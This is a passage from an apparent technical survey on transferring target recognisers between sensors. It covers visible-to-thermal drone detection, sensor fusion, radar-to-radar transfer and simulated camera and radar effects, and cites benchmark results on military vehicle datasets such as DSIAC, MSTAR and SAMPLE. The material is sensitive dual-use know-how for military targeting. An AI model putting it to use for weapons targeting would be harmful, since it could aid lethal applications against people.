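The thermal contrast between a parked vehicle and the ground can reverse through the day, as it did for the bridge over the river. Thin steel warms faster than soil after sunrise and cools faster under a clear night sky, so the vehicle may be brighter than the ground at noon and darker before dawn, and can briefly match it in between. A running engine may still produce a bright patch on a dark vehicle.

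Thermal images also usually have fewer pixels than visible ones. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) uses five collections of paired visible and thermal drone images, and the thermal detectors all had 640 × 512 pixels. One collection stores its thermal images at 1920 × 1080, which makes the vehicles larger but adds no detail.

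A vehicle's outline, its proportions and the arrangement of its large parts, such as a turret on a hull, are the cues most likely to appear in both visible and thermal images. Even the outline can be incomplete in the thermal image if part of the vehicle is as warm as the ground behind it.

### Visible-trained detectors on thermal images

The most direct military test uses the US Army's DSIAC collection, recorded in 2006 with commercial visible and mid-wave cameras. *Meta-UDA* (2021) trained a detector on visible images of eight vehicle types and tested it on mid-wave images. It then adapted the detector with unlabelled thermal images, using adversarial alignment and a method that finds a good starting point for training. It also tested pedestrian detection on KAIST, a driving dataset.

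*SS-DC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a newer detector by self-training on two versions of the FLIR driving dataset. One has closely aligned visible and thermal images, while the other has separately labelled images and more varied conditions. The table gives average precision (AP) in percent. The two FLIR rows use different scoring rules, so only their shares of the gap are comparable.

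| Thermal test images | Baseline | Adapted | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIAC vehicles at 1 km | 32.2 | 41.9 | 100 | 14% |
| DSIAC vehicles at 5 km | 0.0 | 1.1 | 26.1 | 4% |
| DSIAC vehicles at 1–5 km | 5.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 | 6% |
| KAIST pedestrians | 9.1 | 24.6 | 43.9 | 45% |
| FLIR, aligned version | 37.7 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 102% |
| FLIR, varied version | 31.8 | 48.0 | 64.2 | 50% |

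At 1 km, the military vehicles were large and clear, so nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. The size of the gap is less certain, because *Meta-UDA* took its training and test images from the same set of videos, in which each vehicle drives in two full circles. A detector trained on thermal images could therefore have been trained on almost the same views as those in the test, which would inflate the ceiling. The study also describes the ceiling inconsistently, as a test on thermal images in one place and on visible images in another.

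The low ceiling at 5 km may reflect a weak detector as well as lost information. *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* reports that a classifier trained on cropped mid-wave images of the DSIAC vehicles was 99.5 percent accurate at 1 km and 93.6 percent accurate at 5 km. That study also divided its images at random, so these figures are probably too high, but they still suggest that much of the identifying detail remained at 5 km and that the older detector had trouble finding such small targets.

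Adaptation did not help every vehicle. At 1 km, it raised AP for the BRDM-2 scout car from 23.9 to 67.4 but lowered it for the pickup truck from 26.9 to 16.6. AP for the BTR-70 troop carrier was about 81 with or without adaptation, possibly because its shape was distinctive enough in both bands.

The same method recovered far more of the gap on KAIST than on DSIAC. One likely reason is that the KAIST detector only had to find people, while the DSIAC detector also had to name the type of vehicle. Results on driving images may therefore overstate how well adaptation would work for military identification.

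Zhang and colleagues' results also depend on the type of object. On the varied FLIR images, adaptation closed 73 percent of the gap for cars but only 34 percent for traffic lights. A car keeps its outline in a thermal image, while a traffic light loses the colours that make it easy to recognise in a visible image.

In the comparison, D3T, a 2024 method that uses two teachers to handle visible and thermal images, scored 69.3 on the aligned images, close to the ceiling, but 43.0 on the varied ones. A high score on the aligned images is therefore a poor predictor of performance in more varied conditions.

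### Artificial thermal images

Another approach is to turn labelled visible images into artificial thermal ones and train a detector on them with the original bounding boxes. By the data-processing inequality, the artificial image cannot contain more information about a vehicle's temperature than the visible image did. Sunlight and shade in a visible image give some clues to temperature, but two identical parked tanks can look the same even if one arrived five minutes ago and the other has stood cold all night. Eker and colleagues list engine heat, earlier weather and the way materials retain heat among the causes of thermal differences that a visible image does not reliably reveal.

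Suppose that half the vehicles in the training pairs have a thermal pixel value of 200 and half have 80, that the ground around them has 140, and that the visible images don't show which vehicles are which. A generator trained to minimise the average squared error will give every vehicle a value of 140, the average of the two, and the vehicles will disappear into the ground. Newer generators can instead produce one of several plausible versions, which looks realistic but may be wrong for that particular vehicle.

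A wrong temperature in a translated image does less harm when the image is used to train a detector than when an analyst relies on it. A detector can learn from a plausible hot tank even if the real tank was cold. But an analyst who translated a visible image to find out whether a tank had recently moved would learn nothing new and might be misled.

Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested visible-to-thermal translation on drone images of vehicles. They trained several generators on visible-thermal pairs from three collections, including 23,529 pairs from DroneVehicle. They then translated labelled visible images from two other collections, Kust4K and VTUAV, and added the results to the detector's training set. They tested the detector on real thermal images from Kust4K and VTUAV.

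The best generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5, guided by the visible image. When Eker and colleagues added the translated images to real thermal training images from the first three collections, the detector's AP on Kust4K rose from 50.8 to 60.1. On VTUAV it rose from 25.6 to 38.4. Because the baseline detector was already trained on thermal images, these gains measure how much translation adds to existing thermal data, not how much it improves a detector trained on visible images. Real thermal images from the new collections still gave higher scores.

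Some of the gain on VTUAV probably came from the viewpoint. Its drone flew at 5 to 20 m, while the drones in the first three collections flew mostly at 40 to 120 m, so the translated images showed vehicles at a more suitable size and angle. The thermal appearance must have helped too, because artificial thermal images worked better than the same visible images in colour or greyscale.

Generating several thermal versions of each visible image added 1.1 points on VTUAV, and varying the generator's text prompts added 3.3. This fits the idea that one visible image can correspond to many heat patterns, and that a detector benefits from training on more than one.

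The generators' training pairs may include too few night scenes, because Eker and colleagues discarded pairs that software could not align, and most of these had dark visible images. A generator trained mainly on well-lit scenes may learn the heat patterns of sunlit vehicles, but thermal detectors are most useful after dark.

### Labels, paired images and small adjustments

On the DSIAC vehicles, labelling a small fraction of the visible images greatly improved transfer in the opposite direction, from thermal to visible. In *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation*, a classifier trained on labelled mid-wave images and unlabelled visible ones was 76.6 percent accurate on visible images. Labels for 1 percent of the visible images raised this to 88.5 percent, and labels for 10 percent raised it to 97.1 percent, close to the ceiling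 of 99.3. However, 1 percent of this large collection is probably still more than a thousand images, and they come from the same set of videos as the test images, so a thousand labels from one thermal flight might help much less on the next.

The same method did worse on ships. With labels only for visible images, it was 55.4 percent accurate on infrared images of six kinds of ship, compared with 86.0 percent for a classifier trained on labelled infrared images. A classifier trained and tested on visible images reached 96.7 percent, so the infrared images may have contained less useful detail, but most of the shortfall after adaptation still came from the mismatch between visible and infrared images. The study reports no results without adaptation for either the ships or the DSIAC vehicles, so it does not show how much adaptation helped.

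If a visible and a thermal camera record the same scene at the same moment, the boxes a detector draws on the visible image can serve as labels for the thermal one. *Thermal-Det* (Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues, 2026) combined this form of teaching with training on more than a million artificial thermal images. The team, which includes a researcher from the US Army Research Laboratory, started with Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that accepts object names as input. On aligned FLIR images, AP50 rose from 63.6 to 66.4 without any thermal labels. In a separate test on FLIR images, AP rose by 6.1 points, of which 2.1 came from the visible-image teaching. The method has a weakness at night, when the visible image may contain very little that the detector can find.

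Fine-tuning on labelled thermal images can make a detector useless on visible-light images. *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors* (2024) measured this with YOLO-World, another general-purpose detector, and LLVIP, a surveillance dataset of pedestrians in low light. The table gives AP50 on LLVIP's thermal images and on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs.

| Version of YOLO-World | Thermal images | Ordinary photographs |
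|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 51.9 |
| Final layers fine-tuned | 93.6 | 0.7 |
| All visual layers fine-tuned | 97.4 | 0.1 |
| Image adjusted before detection | 95.6 | 51.9 |

In the last version, the detector stays fixed. A small added network alters each thermal image, and a second set of learned values adjusts the detector's representation of the word "person". Switching both off restores the original detector. This could suit a drone that carries visible and thermal cameras but has little memory. The adjustment still needs labels, and LLVIP has 12,025 labelled thermal training images. LLVIP is also a much easier test than telling military vehicles apart, because it has only one type of object, which is usually large and warm.

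### General-purpose models

Detectors pretrained on large image collections perform better on thermal images without adaptation than earlier detectors did, as they do after other changes of domain. On the aligned FLIR images, Zhang and colleagues' visible-trained baseline scored 37.7, while Grounding DINO scored 63.6 with no thermal training. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) reports scores of about 74 for two older detectors trained on thermal images from this dataset. The tests differ in their details, but the gap between detectors with and without thermal training is clearly smaller than it was.

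This success did not extend to FLIR-V2, a version of the FLIR thermal dataset with more object types, on which Grounding DINO's AP50 was only 14.4. Ranasinghe and colleagues' adapted detector reached 17.3, but scored almost zero on motorcycles and traffic lights. They found similar weaknesses in a fully supervised detector, and attributed them partly to small targets and weak thermal contrast.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have also had mixed results. *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, 2025) tested 19 of them on visible-thermal pairs, and even the strongest struggled. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on thermal images of people. Many could tell a thermal image from a visible one almost perfectly, but when counting people in FLIR images, the best vision-language model without thermal training was wrong by an average of 2.8 people,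 compared with 1.7 for human annotators. Fine-tuning one model, Qwen-VL 2.5, cut its error from 3.6 to 1.9, so its unfamiliarity with the images caused much of its difficulty.

Reading temperature differences was harder. Humans correctly compared the temperatures of two people's body parts 84 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74 percent, while the open models scored between 37 and 61 percent, around the level of guessing. Some models answered 37 °C, normal body temperature, whatever the image showed. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so these scores do not measure current performance. Neither benchmark tests whether models can identify military vehicles.

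### Using both sensors

A drone that carries both cameras can give both images to one model, which is called fusion. The two images together contain at least as much information as either one alone, but a model may not combine them well. On the aligned FLIR images, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 64.9 with visible images, 74.4 with thermal images and 73.1 with both. YOLOv5 scored 67.8, 73.9 and 73.0. These standard detectors were not designed for fusion, and the small drop from thermal images alone may be chance, but a second camera does not guarantee a better result.

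*Thermo-VL* (2026) shows that the method of combining visible and thermal images can affect accuracy substantially. On one set of questions about visible-thermal pairs, the vision-language model Molmo was 75.8 percent accurate, while a model with the same language and vision components, but designed for fusion, reached 89.0 percent.

Fusion can also make a recogniser worse when one sensor fails. Suppose a system averages the confidence of a visible and a thermal detector and reports any target above 0.5. At night, the thermal detector gives a vehicle a confidence of 0.8 and the visible detector gives it 0.1. The average is 0.45, so the system misses a vehicle that the thermal detector would have detected on its own. A network that merges features inside its layers can fail in the same way if its training images always came from two working cameras. This failure is due to training mismatch,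 since the thermal image still contains the necessary detail.

Darkness can degrade visible images even when the camera works properly. *DGE-YOLO* (2025) found that many targets in drone images taken in the dark were difficult to detect in the visible band. A system can easily recognise a completely black frame and switch to a model trained on thermal images alone, but partial failures are harder to notice. For example, a vehicle that cools to the temperature of the ground disappears from the thermal image while the rest of the picture looks normal. *EGM-Det* (2026) explains that the reliability of each sensor in drone images can change sharply with light, background, target size and local image quality, and that a fusion model may pass on the unreliable signal.

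Randomly blanking either the visible or the infrared image during training should make a model less dependent on having both. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) studies missing sensors using driving and surveillance datasets, so its results may not apply to small vehicles seen from above.

Misalignment can put the vehicle in different places in the two images, even when both are clear. Suppose the two cameras record 40 milliseconds apart while the drone pitches or rolls at 0.5 radians per second. In the thermal camera of the earlier examples, the scene moves by 22 pixels between the two exposures. At 100 m, a vehicle measures about 76 by 32 pixels, so its positions in the two images still partly overlap. At 400 m, it measures 19 by 8 pixels, and they do not overlap. A good gimbal would remove most of this shift, and triggering both cameras together would remove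 nearly all of it.

Tests of visible-thermal fusion often exclude poorly aligned image pairs. The aligned FLIR dataset contains selected pairs that were aligned by hand, and Eker and colleagues rejected drone pairs that needed too much shifting, rotation or shear. Scores on these images therefore depend on an alignment that a small drone may not achieve in flight.

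## Transfer between radars and from optical to radar images

Labelled radar images are expensive because someone has to fly a radar over the targets and an expert usually has to label the results. A team with a new radar may therefore start with a recogniser trained on another radar's images, or with a network trained on photographs.

### What changes with the radar

A new radar usually differs from the old one in resolution, band, polarization, incidence angle, noise, speckle and image-formation software all at once. ConvNeXt kept about nine-tenths of its matched score in ATRNet-STAR tests, but those tests changed only the band or the polarization.

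Different software can produce different images from the same echoes. The pulse's bandwidth B limits the range resolution to c/(2B), where c is the speed of light, or 5 cm for a bandwidth of 3 GHz. Every bright reflector produces sidelobes, which are fainter false echoes on either side of it. Software can suppress them by weighting the data, but this widens the central peak and coarsens the resolution. One program may store amplitude and another its square, intensity. A corner 100 times as bright as the ground in the first image is 10,000 times as bright in the second, although both images contain the same information.

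A higher noise floor can remove information. Suppose bare ground returns an echo 10 times as strong as one radar's noise and 1.6 times as strong as another's. A radar shadow contains only noise, while the ground's brightness is the sum of echo and noise. The ground is therefore 11 times as bright as a vehicle's shadow in the first image but only 2.6 times as bright in the second, where speckle may hide the shadow's edge.

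*SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song et al., 2026) models speckle as x = s × n, where x is the pixel's intensity, s is the true strength of the echo, and n is a random factor with a mean of 1. Averaging L independent looks at the scene gives n a variance of 1/L. With one look, the standard deviation of the intensity is therefore as large as s. Four looks halve it but make the resolution coarser.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction and Automated Target Recognition*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Geldmacher (2020) changed only the noise in MSTAR images. A network trained on clean images had an average recall of 95.4 percent over eleven classes. Adding random noise of up to 20 percent of the maximum pixel value to the test images reduced recall to 11.5 percent, close to guessing. Retraining on equally noisy images raised it to 92.5 percent, so the mismatch between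 training and test images accounted for 81 of the 84 points lost. Geldmacher added the noise to finished images, which only roughly imitates a higher noise floor.

### Vehicles seen by three radars

*SED-FOD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested vehicle detection across three airborne radars from Sandia National Laboratories. FARAD-X (X-band) and FARAD-Ka (Ka-band, wavelength about 0.8 cm) imaged a university campus in New Mexico in 2015. MiniSAR (Ku-band) imaged an air force base in 2005. All images have a resolution of 0.1 m and similar viewing angles.

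Without adaptation, detectors trained on FARAD-X and FARAD-Ka had an AP50 of 22.5 and 25.8 on MiniSAR images. Detectors trained on MiniSAR scored 19.4 on FARAD-X and 22.6 on FARAD-Ka. A difference in resolution cannot explain these low scores, and the change of band is unlikely to be the main cause. ConvNeXt coped well with the same change from X-band to Ku-band in ATRNet-STAR, although its task was classification. Differences in surroundings and processing, and the ten years between the collections, may matter more. Training on one FARAD radar and testing on the other would better isolate the effect of the band, because both imaged the same campus within about two months, but this is not among the four transfers Yang and colleagues tested.

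They then added a few labelled MiniSAR images to the training set. The table gives AP50 for the transfer from FARAD-X. Fine-tuning retrains only the later layers on the MiniSAR images. AsyFOD, an earlier method, also trains on the FARAD-X images and moves their features closer to those of the MiniSAR images.

| Labelled MiniSAR images | Fine-tuning | AsyFOD, corrected | SED-FOD |
|---|---|---|---|
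| 1 | 19.4 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 36.8 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 41.0 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

With eight labelled images, SED-FOD gained nearly 54 points over the unadapted detector, so at least that much of the original loss came from training mismatch. The share of the gap that it recovered is unknown because the study gives no fully supervised result for comparison. Some of the gain may also come from training on scenes that appear in the test images. Zhou and colleagues list only 20 full-size MiniSAR images, and Yang and colleagues cut theirs into about 100 smaller ones, so the labelled and test images may show parts of the same scene.

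SED-FOD aligns only part of the detector's features. Four other branches, called experts, can keep details specific to each radar, and the network learns how to weight them. Aligning all the features instead lowered the average score from 63.4 to 58.1, which supports the idea that full alignment discards useful evidence. The claim that the experts specialise by radar has less support. Each expert received between 23 and 29 percent of the weight on both radars' images, and no weight changed by more than 2 percentage points between radars.

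A programming error in the published AsyFOD code affected the results more than SED-FOD's new design did. The error stopped the alignment penalty from influencing training. Correcting it raised AsyFOD's average from 47.1 to 60.4, 3 points below SED-FOD. SED-FOD's own score fell by 2.5 points when the number of labelled images rose from eight to ten, so its 3-point lead may be partly due to chance.

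In the transfer from MiniSAR to FARAD-Ka, one labelled image raised SED-FOD's score only from 22.6 to 23.9. The training set for that transfer had 80 MiniSAR images, compared with about 250 images in the transfers from FARAD.

### Changes of resolution

Qin, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment*, moved detectors from fine to coarse images and from coarse to fine. They enlarged the coarse images to keep targets the same size in pixels. Their method, CR-Net, uses unlabelled images from the new resolution and aligns targets whose bright points have similar arrangements. The table gives AP50.

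| Target | Training images | Test images | Unadapted | CR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 44.9 | 71.8 |
| Vehicles | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 27.1 | 65.2 |
| Aircraft | 3 m | 1 m | 14.5 | 56.3 |
| Aircraft | 1 m | 3 m | 24.0 | 52.4 |

The unadapted detectors did poorly in both directions, so finer test images do not guarantee better results. Qin and colleagues give no score for a detector trained and tested at the same resolution, so it is unclear how much the change of resolution lowered performance.

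The vehicle tests show the effect of resolution more clearly because both sets of images come from a Ka-band FARAD radar. A car 5 m long spans 50 resolution cells at 0.1 m and 10 at 0.5 m, so the coarse images have lost detail. But CR-Net gained 38 points on them without new labels, so training mismatch caused much of the difficulty. These gains may be somewhat too high, because the researchers compared settings by their scores in the deployment domain. The method also needs a check that excludes unreliable matches. Without it, the F1 score for aircraft collapsed after about 2,000 training steps.

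The aircraft tests change the satellite and radar band as well as the resolution. The 3 m images come from TerraSAR-X, an X-band satellite, and the 1 m images come from Gaofen-3, a C-band satellite. The viewing angle may also differ. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that parts of an aircraft that face away from the radar, such as an engine or a wing tip, often return a weak echo or none.

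High scores on standard ship detection datasets are weak evidence of transfer between radars. *SARATR-X* (2024) reports an AP50 of 97.3 on SSDD, which contains images from RADARSAT-2, TerraSAR-X and Sentinel-1. The usual train-test split mixes the satellites, so a detector trains on images from all three. Training on two satellites and testing on the third would measure transfer directly.

### Unfamiliar polarizations

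*CrossEarth-SAR* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared large pre-trained networks on 22 changes of radar data. The networks labelled land cover, such as water, roads and buildings, so the results are only indirect evidence about vehicles. A field covers thousands of pixels and has a characteristic texture, while a vehicle may consist of a few bright points.

In the polarization tests, a model trains on images in HH or VV alone and labels images that combine all polarizations, or the reverse. Ye and colleagues kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained only a decoder, the part that turns features into a map. The table gives the average intersection over union in percent. SARATR-X was pre-trained on radar images, unlike DINOv2. CrossEarth-SAR is DINOv2 with added expert branches and further training on about 200,000 radar images.

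| Unfamiliar condition | DINOv2 | SARATR-X | CrossEarth-SAR, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 60.2 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
| Region | 36.5 | 20.3 | 40.0 |
| Region and polarization | 14.5 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Region, polarization and band | 23.7 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Region, platform and band | 15.3 | 7.5 | 20.1 |

CrossEarth-SAR led by more than 10 points when only the polarization changed, but by less than 2 over DINOv2 when region, polarization and band all changed. The rows use different datasets, so the lower scores further down the table do not measure how much harm each added change does. There are also no scores for matched conditions. The polarization tests may be milder than a switch from HH to VV, because the combined images include the single polarization.

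### Reusing networks trained on photographs

Pre-training on photographs often helps if the network then trains on labelled radar images. Geldmacher compared three versions of VGG16, an older convolutional network, using 200 MSTAR training images per class. The table gives their average recall in percent. The noise in the third column is up to 5 percent of the maximum pixel value, and only the last column shows results after retraining on noisy images.

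| Training | Clean test images | Slight noise | Heavy noise, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar images only | 95.4 | 76.9 | 92.5 |
| Photographs, then most layers on radar | 98.0 | 69.9 | 90.7 |
| Photographs, then only the final layers on radar | 87.8 | 74.7 | 77.1 |

Pre-training on photographs apparently worked well for the early layers, while the later layers needed training on radar images. The benefit on clean images was small and disappeared when noise was added. The version that scored best on clean images scored worst with slight noise, so a developer should not assume that optical pre-training makes a recogniser robust to a different radar.

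*SARATR-X* compared types of pre-training on a harder test with 25 kinds of vehicle, ship and aircraft. Each network stayed almost entirely fixed while a simple classifier was trained on a few labelled radar images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pre-training | 5 labelled images per class | 20 labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Radar images | 64.9 | 79.9 |
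| Photographs, then radar images | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| The same, with edge targets | 76.5 | 85.1 |

Radar pre-training did better than photographs with only about an eighth as many images, and the combination did better still. In the first three rows, the network learned by filling in hidden parts of an image pixel by pixel, which on radar images also means trying to predict random speckle. In the last row, it instead predicted the strength of edges at several scales, using

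G = log(M₁/M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the average brightness on opposite sides of a point. Averaging reduces speckle, and doubling the brightness of the whole image leaves the ratio unchanged. The edge targets helped most when labels were scarcest.

Preparing the radar image properly can matter as much as choosing a network. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher tested more than thirty network designs developed for optical images on ten types of military vehicle. Each combination of network and image preparation was trained 100 times on 806 simulated radar images and tested on 539 measured ones. Radar pixel values can span a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, so the linear scaling common for photographs squeezes most of the image into a tiny range near zero, and a few very bright pixels dominate training.

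The most reliable alternative kept the 400 brightest of the 16,384 pixels and reduced their brightness to six levels. With this method, many network designs made for optical images did fairly well, though designs made for radar generally did better. The method may reduce differences between radars, because changing the overall brightness does not change which pixels are brightest, but Kreucher did not test this. The method discards the vehicle's shadow. Each run also trained the network on radar images, so the study supports reusing optical designs more than reusing what networks learned from photographs.

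Applying a recogniser trained only on photographs directly to radar images is much less promising. Fixed features learned from photographs did worse than radar features in both Geldmacher's thesis and *SARATR-X*, even when the final layers were trained on radar labels. Without that training, the final layers would also remain fitted to photographs, in which a car has windows and a continuous outline.

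Developers therefore usually add an adaptation step, but a method that works for one change of sensor may not suit another. Qin and colleagues' comparison included IDA and HSANet, two methods designed for transfer from optical to radar images. When the transfer was from coarse to fine radar images, IDA scored 20.1 on aircraft and HSANet scored 19.3, compared with 14.5 without adaptation and 56.3 for CR-Net.

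Optical models can also supply labels for radar images. Ye and colleagues ran one on optical images of the ground and assigned its labels to the matching radar images. This works for forests and roads, but a vehicle may have moved between the two images.

### Does more radar pre-training solve the problem?

Radar pre-training reduces the number of labels a recogniser needs. With one labelled image per class, SARATR-X was 93.4 percent accurate on MSTAR vehicles at a changed depression angle, compared with 62.1 percent for the best earlier method. Its advantage was much smaller when the vehicles had a different configuration, at 65.0 percent against 62.8. However, its pre-training set included other MSTAR images, so neither the radar nor the vehicles were new to it.

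Some newer results also come from tests on collections used for pre-training. Li and colleagues pre-trained SARATR-X-v2 on about 320,000 images from 17 datasets, and it had the best score on 10 of 12 benchmarks. It beat earlier methods by 3.5 points on ATRNet-STAR and 2.8 on MSTAR, but both collections had supplied pre-training images. On four land-cover datasets that had not, it gained 3.2, 0.8 and 0.4 points on three and was slightly behind on the fourth. Pre-training also mattered less when many labels were available. Replacing pixel-based pre-training targets with edge-like ones raised accuracy on MSTAR from 71.7 to 93.4 percent with one label per class, but added only 1.1 points to ship detection after full fine-tuning.

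Training on more radar images does not always improve results. On eight of Ye and colleagues' tests, the original DINOv2 averaged 37.7 percent. Further training on 40,000 labelled radar images lowered the average to 36.5 percent, while training on the full set of about 200,000 raised it to 40.1 percent. Adding the expert branches raised it to 42.9 percent. DINOv2, which had no radar pre-training, also did better than SARATR-X in most of the land-cover tests. However, DINOv2 has five times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show that pre-training on photographs is better than pre-training on radar images.

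Zhou and colleagues argue that optical pre-training reduces the need for labels but may not capture how radar echoes form, which can limit adaptation to new sensors. They argue that better generalisation also requires features that reflect the physics of scattering. Results so far do not show whether enough varied radar data would make such features unnecessary, because few tests use a radar that is new to the model. Yang and colleagues' transfers, for example, would not test SARATR-X on a new radar, because its pre-training data include images from both MiniSAR and FARAD. A fair test would remove all of one radar's images before pre-training, then measure accuracy on that radar with no labels and with a few.

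## Simulated sensor effects and physics-based features

Adapting a recogniser to a new sensor requires images from that sensor, and a developer may have none before its first flight. The developer can partly compensate for the missing images by passing existing training images through a model of the new sensor, or by building physical facts about targets and sensors into the recogniser.

### Training on simulated camera effects

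A camera simulation starts with labelled images that are sharper and less noisy than those of the new camera. Software first undoes their tone curve, so that pixel values are proportional to light. It then processes each image in the order of a real camera:

1. Choose lens, exposure and processing settings at random from the ranges expected in use.
2. Blur the image as the lens and any movement would.
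3. Weight the colours by the sensitivity of the new camera's filters.
4. Add up the light that reaches each of the new camera's pixels during the exposure, up to the full-well capacity.
5. Add random variation in the arriving light, which grows with brightness, and a fixed amount of noise from the electronics.
6. Apply gain control and the tone curve, round to 8 bits, and compress the image.
7. Rescale the boxes, and remove the labels of targets that have vanished.

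Training on blurred or compressed images, which earlier sections described, uses one of these steps alone.

The order in which a simulation applies sensor effects changes the result. Suppose a pixel collects 400 photons, with a random variation of about 20. With a quarter of the exposure, it would collect 100 photons with a variation of 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 20 to 10. Dividing the finished pixel value by four makes the image equally dark but leaves the ratio at 20. Similarly, if the simulation adds noise before a blur that averages 3 × 3 pixels, the blur removes two-thirds of the noise, which a real lens could not do.

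Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, tested a simpler version on street scenes. They applied chromatic aberration (colour fringes from the lens), blur, exposure, noise and a colour shift, in that order, but did not simulate coarser sampling or gain control. They trained detectors on about 21,000 images from each of two computer-generated datasets, with or without altered copies, and tested them on real driving images from KITTI. The table gives AP50 for cars.

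| Added training images | Virtual KITTI | Grand Theft Auto |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| Five camera effects | 62.5 | 55.9 |
| Generic colour shift | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| Independent pixel noise | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Rotation, scaling, shifting and cropping | 55.1 | 50.1 |

Camera effects did better than every generic method on both sets, but the team chose the strength of the camera effects by detection performance and reports no similar tuning for the generic methods. The comparison is also between five camera effects combined and one kind of generic change at a time. No one seems to have compared the same effects in physical and scrambled order, so the benefit of the order itself is unknown.

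With 2,975 Virtual KITTI images, all five effects together raised AP50 by 7.3 points, and chromatic aberration alone raised it by 6.5. This is surprising because colour fringes hide very little of a car. They may have helped by stopping the detector from relying on the perfectly aligned colours of computer graphics, which real training images do not have.

The gain was smaller when both the training and test images came from real cameras. Carlson and colleagues also trained on 2,975 images from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and tested on KITTI. Camera effects raised AP50 from 62.7 to 64.9, while three generic methods reached 63.5 to 63.7. A detector trained on the same number of KITTI images scored 79.1, so the camera effects closed 14 percent of the gap. With training sets of the same size, they closed 30 percent of the gap for Virtual KITTI and 14 percent for Grand Theft Auto.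 Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in the scenes, which a camera model does not change.

*Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a study of flower and pod detection in crops, isolates camera effects more carefully. It adds noise, blur, vignetting (darkening towards the corners), sharpening and other effects to rendered images, and switches off the detector's generic augmentation during synthetic training so that any change in performance comes from the camera effects. The same design would suit a test on vehicles.

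A sensor model covers only the effects its designers included. For example, a thermal simulation without automatic gain control would not prepare a recogniser for the change in contrast when a fire enters the frame. For radar, Zhou and colleagues mention effects such as echoes that bounce between several surfaces, radio interference, and defocusing when a target moves.

### Randomised or faithful simulation?

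Randomised simulation varies the settings widely enough that the real sensor should fall within the range, while faithful simulation is designed to match one sensor closely. Randomised simulation suits an unknown camera but needs many images, since five settings with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations. Faithful simulation needs fewer images but fails if the real camera differs from the simulated one.

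*Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) compared sensor-effect settings drawn at random from hand-set ranges with settings learned from unlabelled images of the deployment domain. Small networks produced the learned settings for each effect, and training adjusted these settings until the altered images resembled the real ones in colour and texture. The training images came from a version of Grand Theft Auto with day and night scenes. The table gives AP50 for cars.

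| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51.0 | 30.1 |
| With random settings | 48.9 | 34.9 |
| With learned settings | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| With CycleGAN translation | 48.8 | 29.3 |

On KITTI, random camera effects made the detector worse. Carlson and colleagues had chosen the ranges for these effects using only daytime images, which may explain the loss. On Cityscapes, the random settings achieved most of the gain without any deployment images. The learned settings varied very little from image to image, so that method came close to imitating a single camera, but the blur setting never settled on a useful value. Carlson and colleagues suggest that real blur does not have the simple Gaussian form they assumed.

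Researchers usually test the fidelity of simulated radar images with SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a dataset the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It pairs measured images of ten military vehicles with simulated ones from the same angles. The usual method is to train a classifier on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones, as Kreucher did with networks designed for photographs.

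SAMPLE is an unusually favourable case because its makers used computer models of the actual vehicles that the radar had imaged, and shifted the measured images to align the targets exactly with the simulated ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that this requires a matching pair of images, which a user in the field would not have. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that real vehicles may differ significantly from the computer models. The simulated backgrounds, which use a uniform rough surface, are less faithful, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes visible differences in speckle and ground brightness.

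Networks trained entirely on SAMPLE's simulated images have exceeded 90 percent accuracy on its measured ones. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues ran a harder test on MSTAR images of the five vehicle types it shares with SAMPLE. A network trained on simulated SAMPLE images was 64.4 percent accurate, while networks trained on measured SAMPLE images reached about 85 percent, so errors in the simulation account for roughly 20 points of the shortfall. The rest comes from differences between the measured SAMPLE and MSTAR images, even though both come from the same collection.

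A few measured images made the simulated ones much more useful. Training on about 45 measured MSTAR images alone gave 77.2 percent accuracy, and pretraining on simulated SAMPLE images raised this to 90.6 percent. In another test by Raeker and colleagues, simulated images halved the number of measured images needed for the same accuracy. The benefit was slight when the simulated images showed different vehicle types.

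### Scattering centres as features

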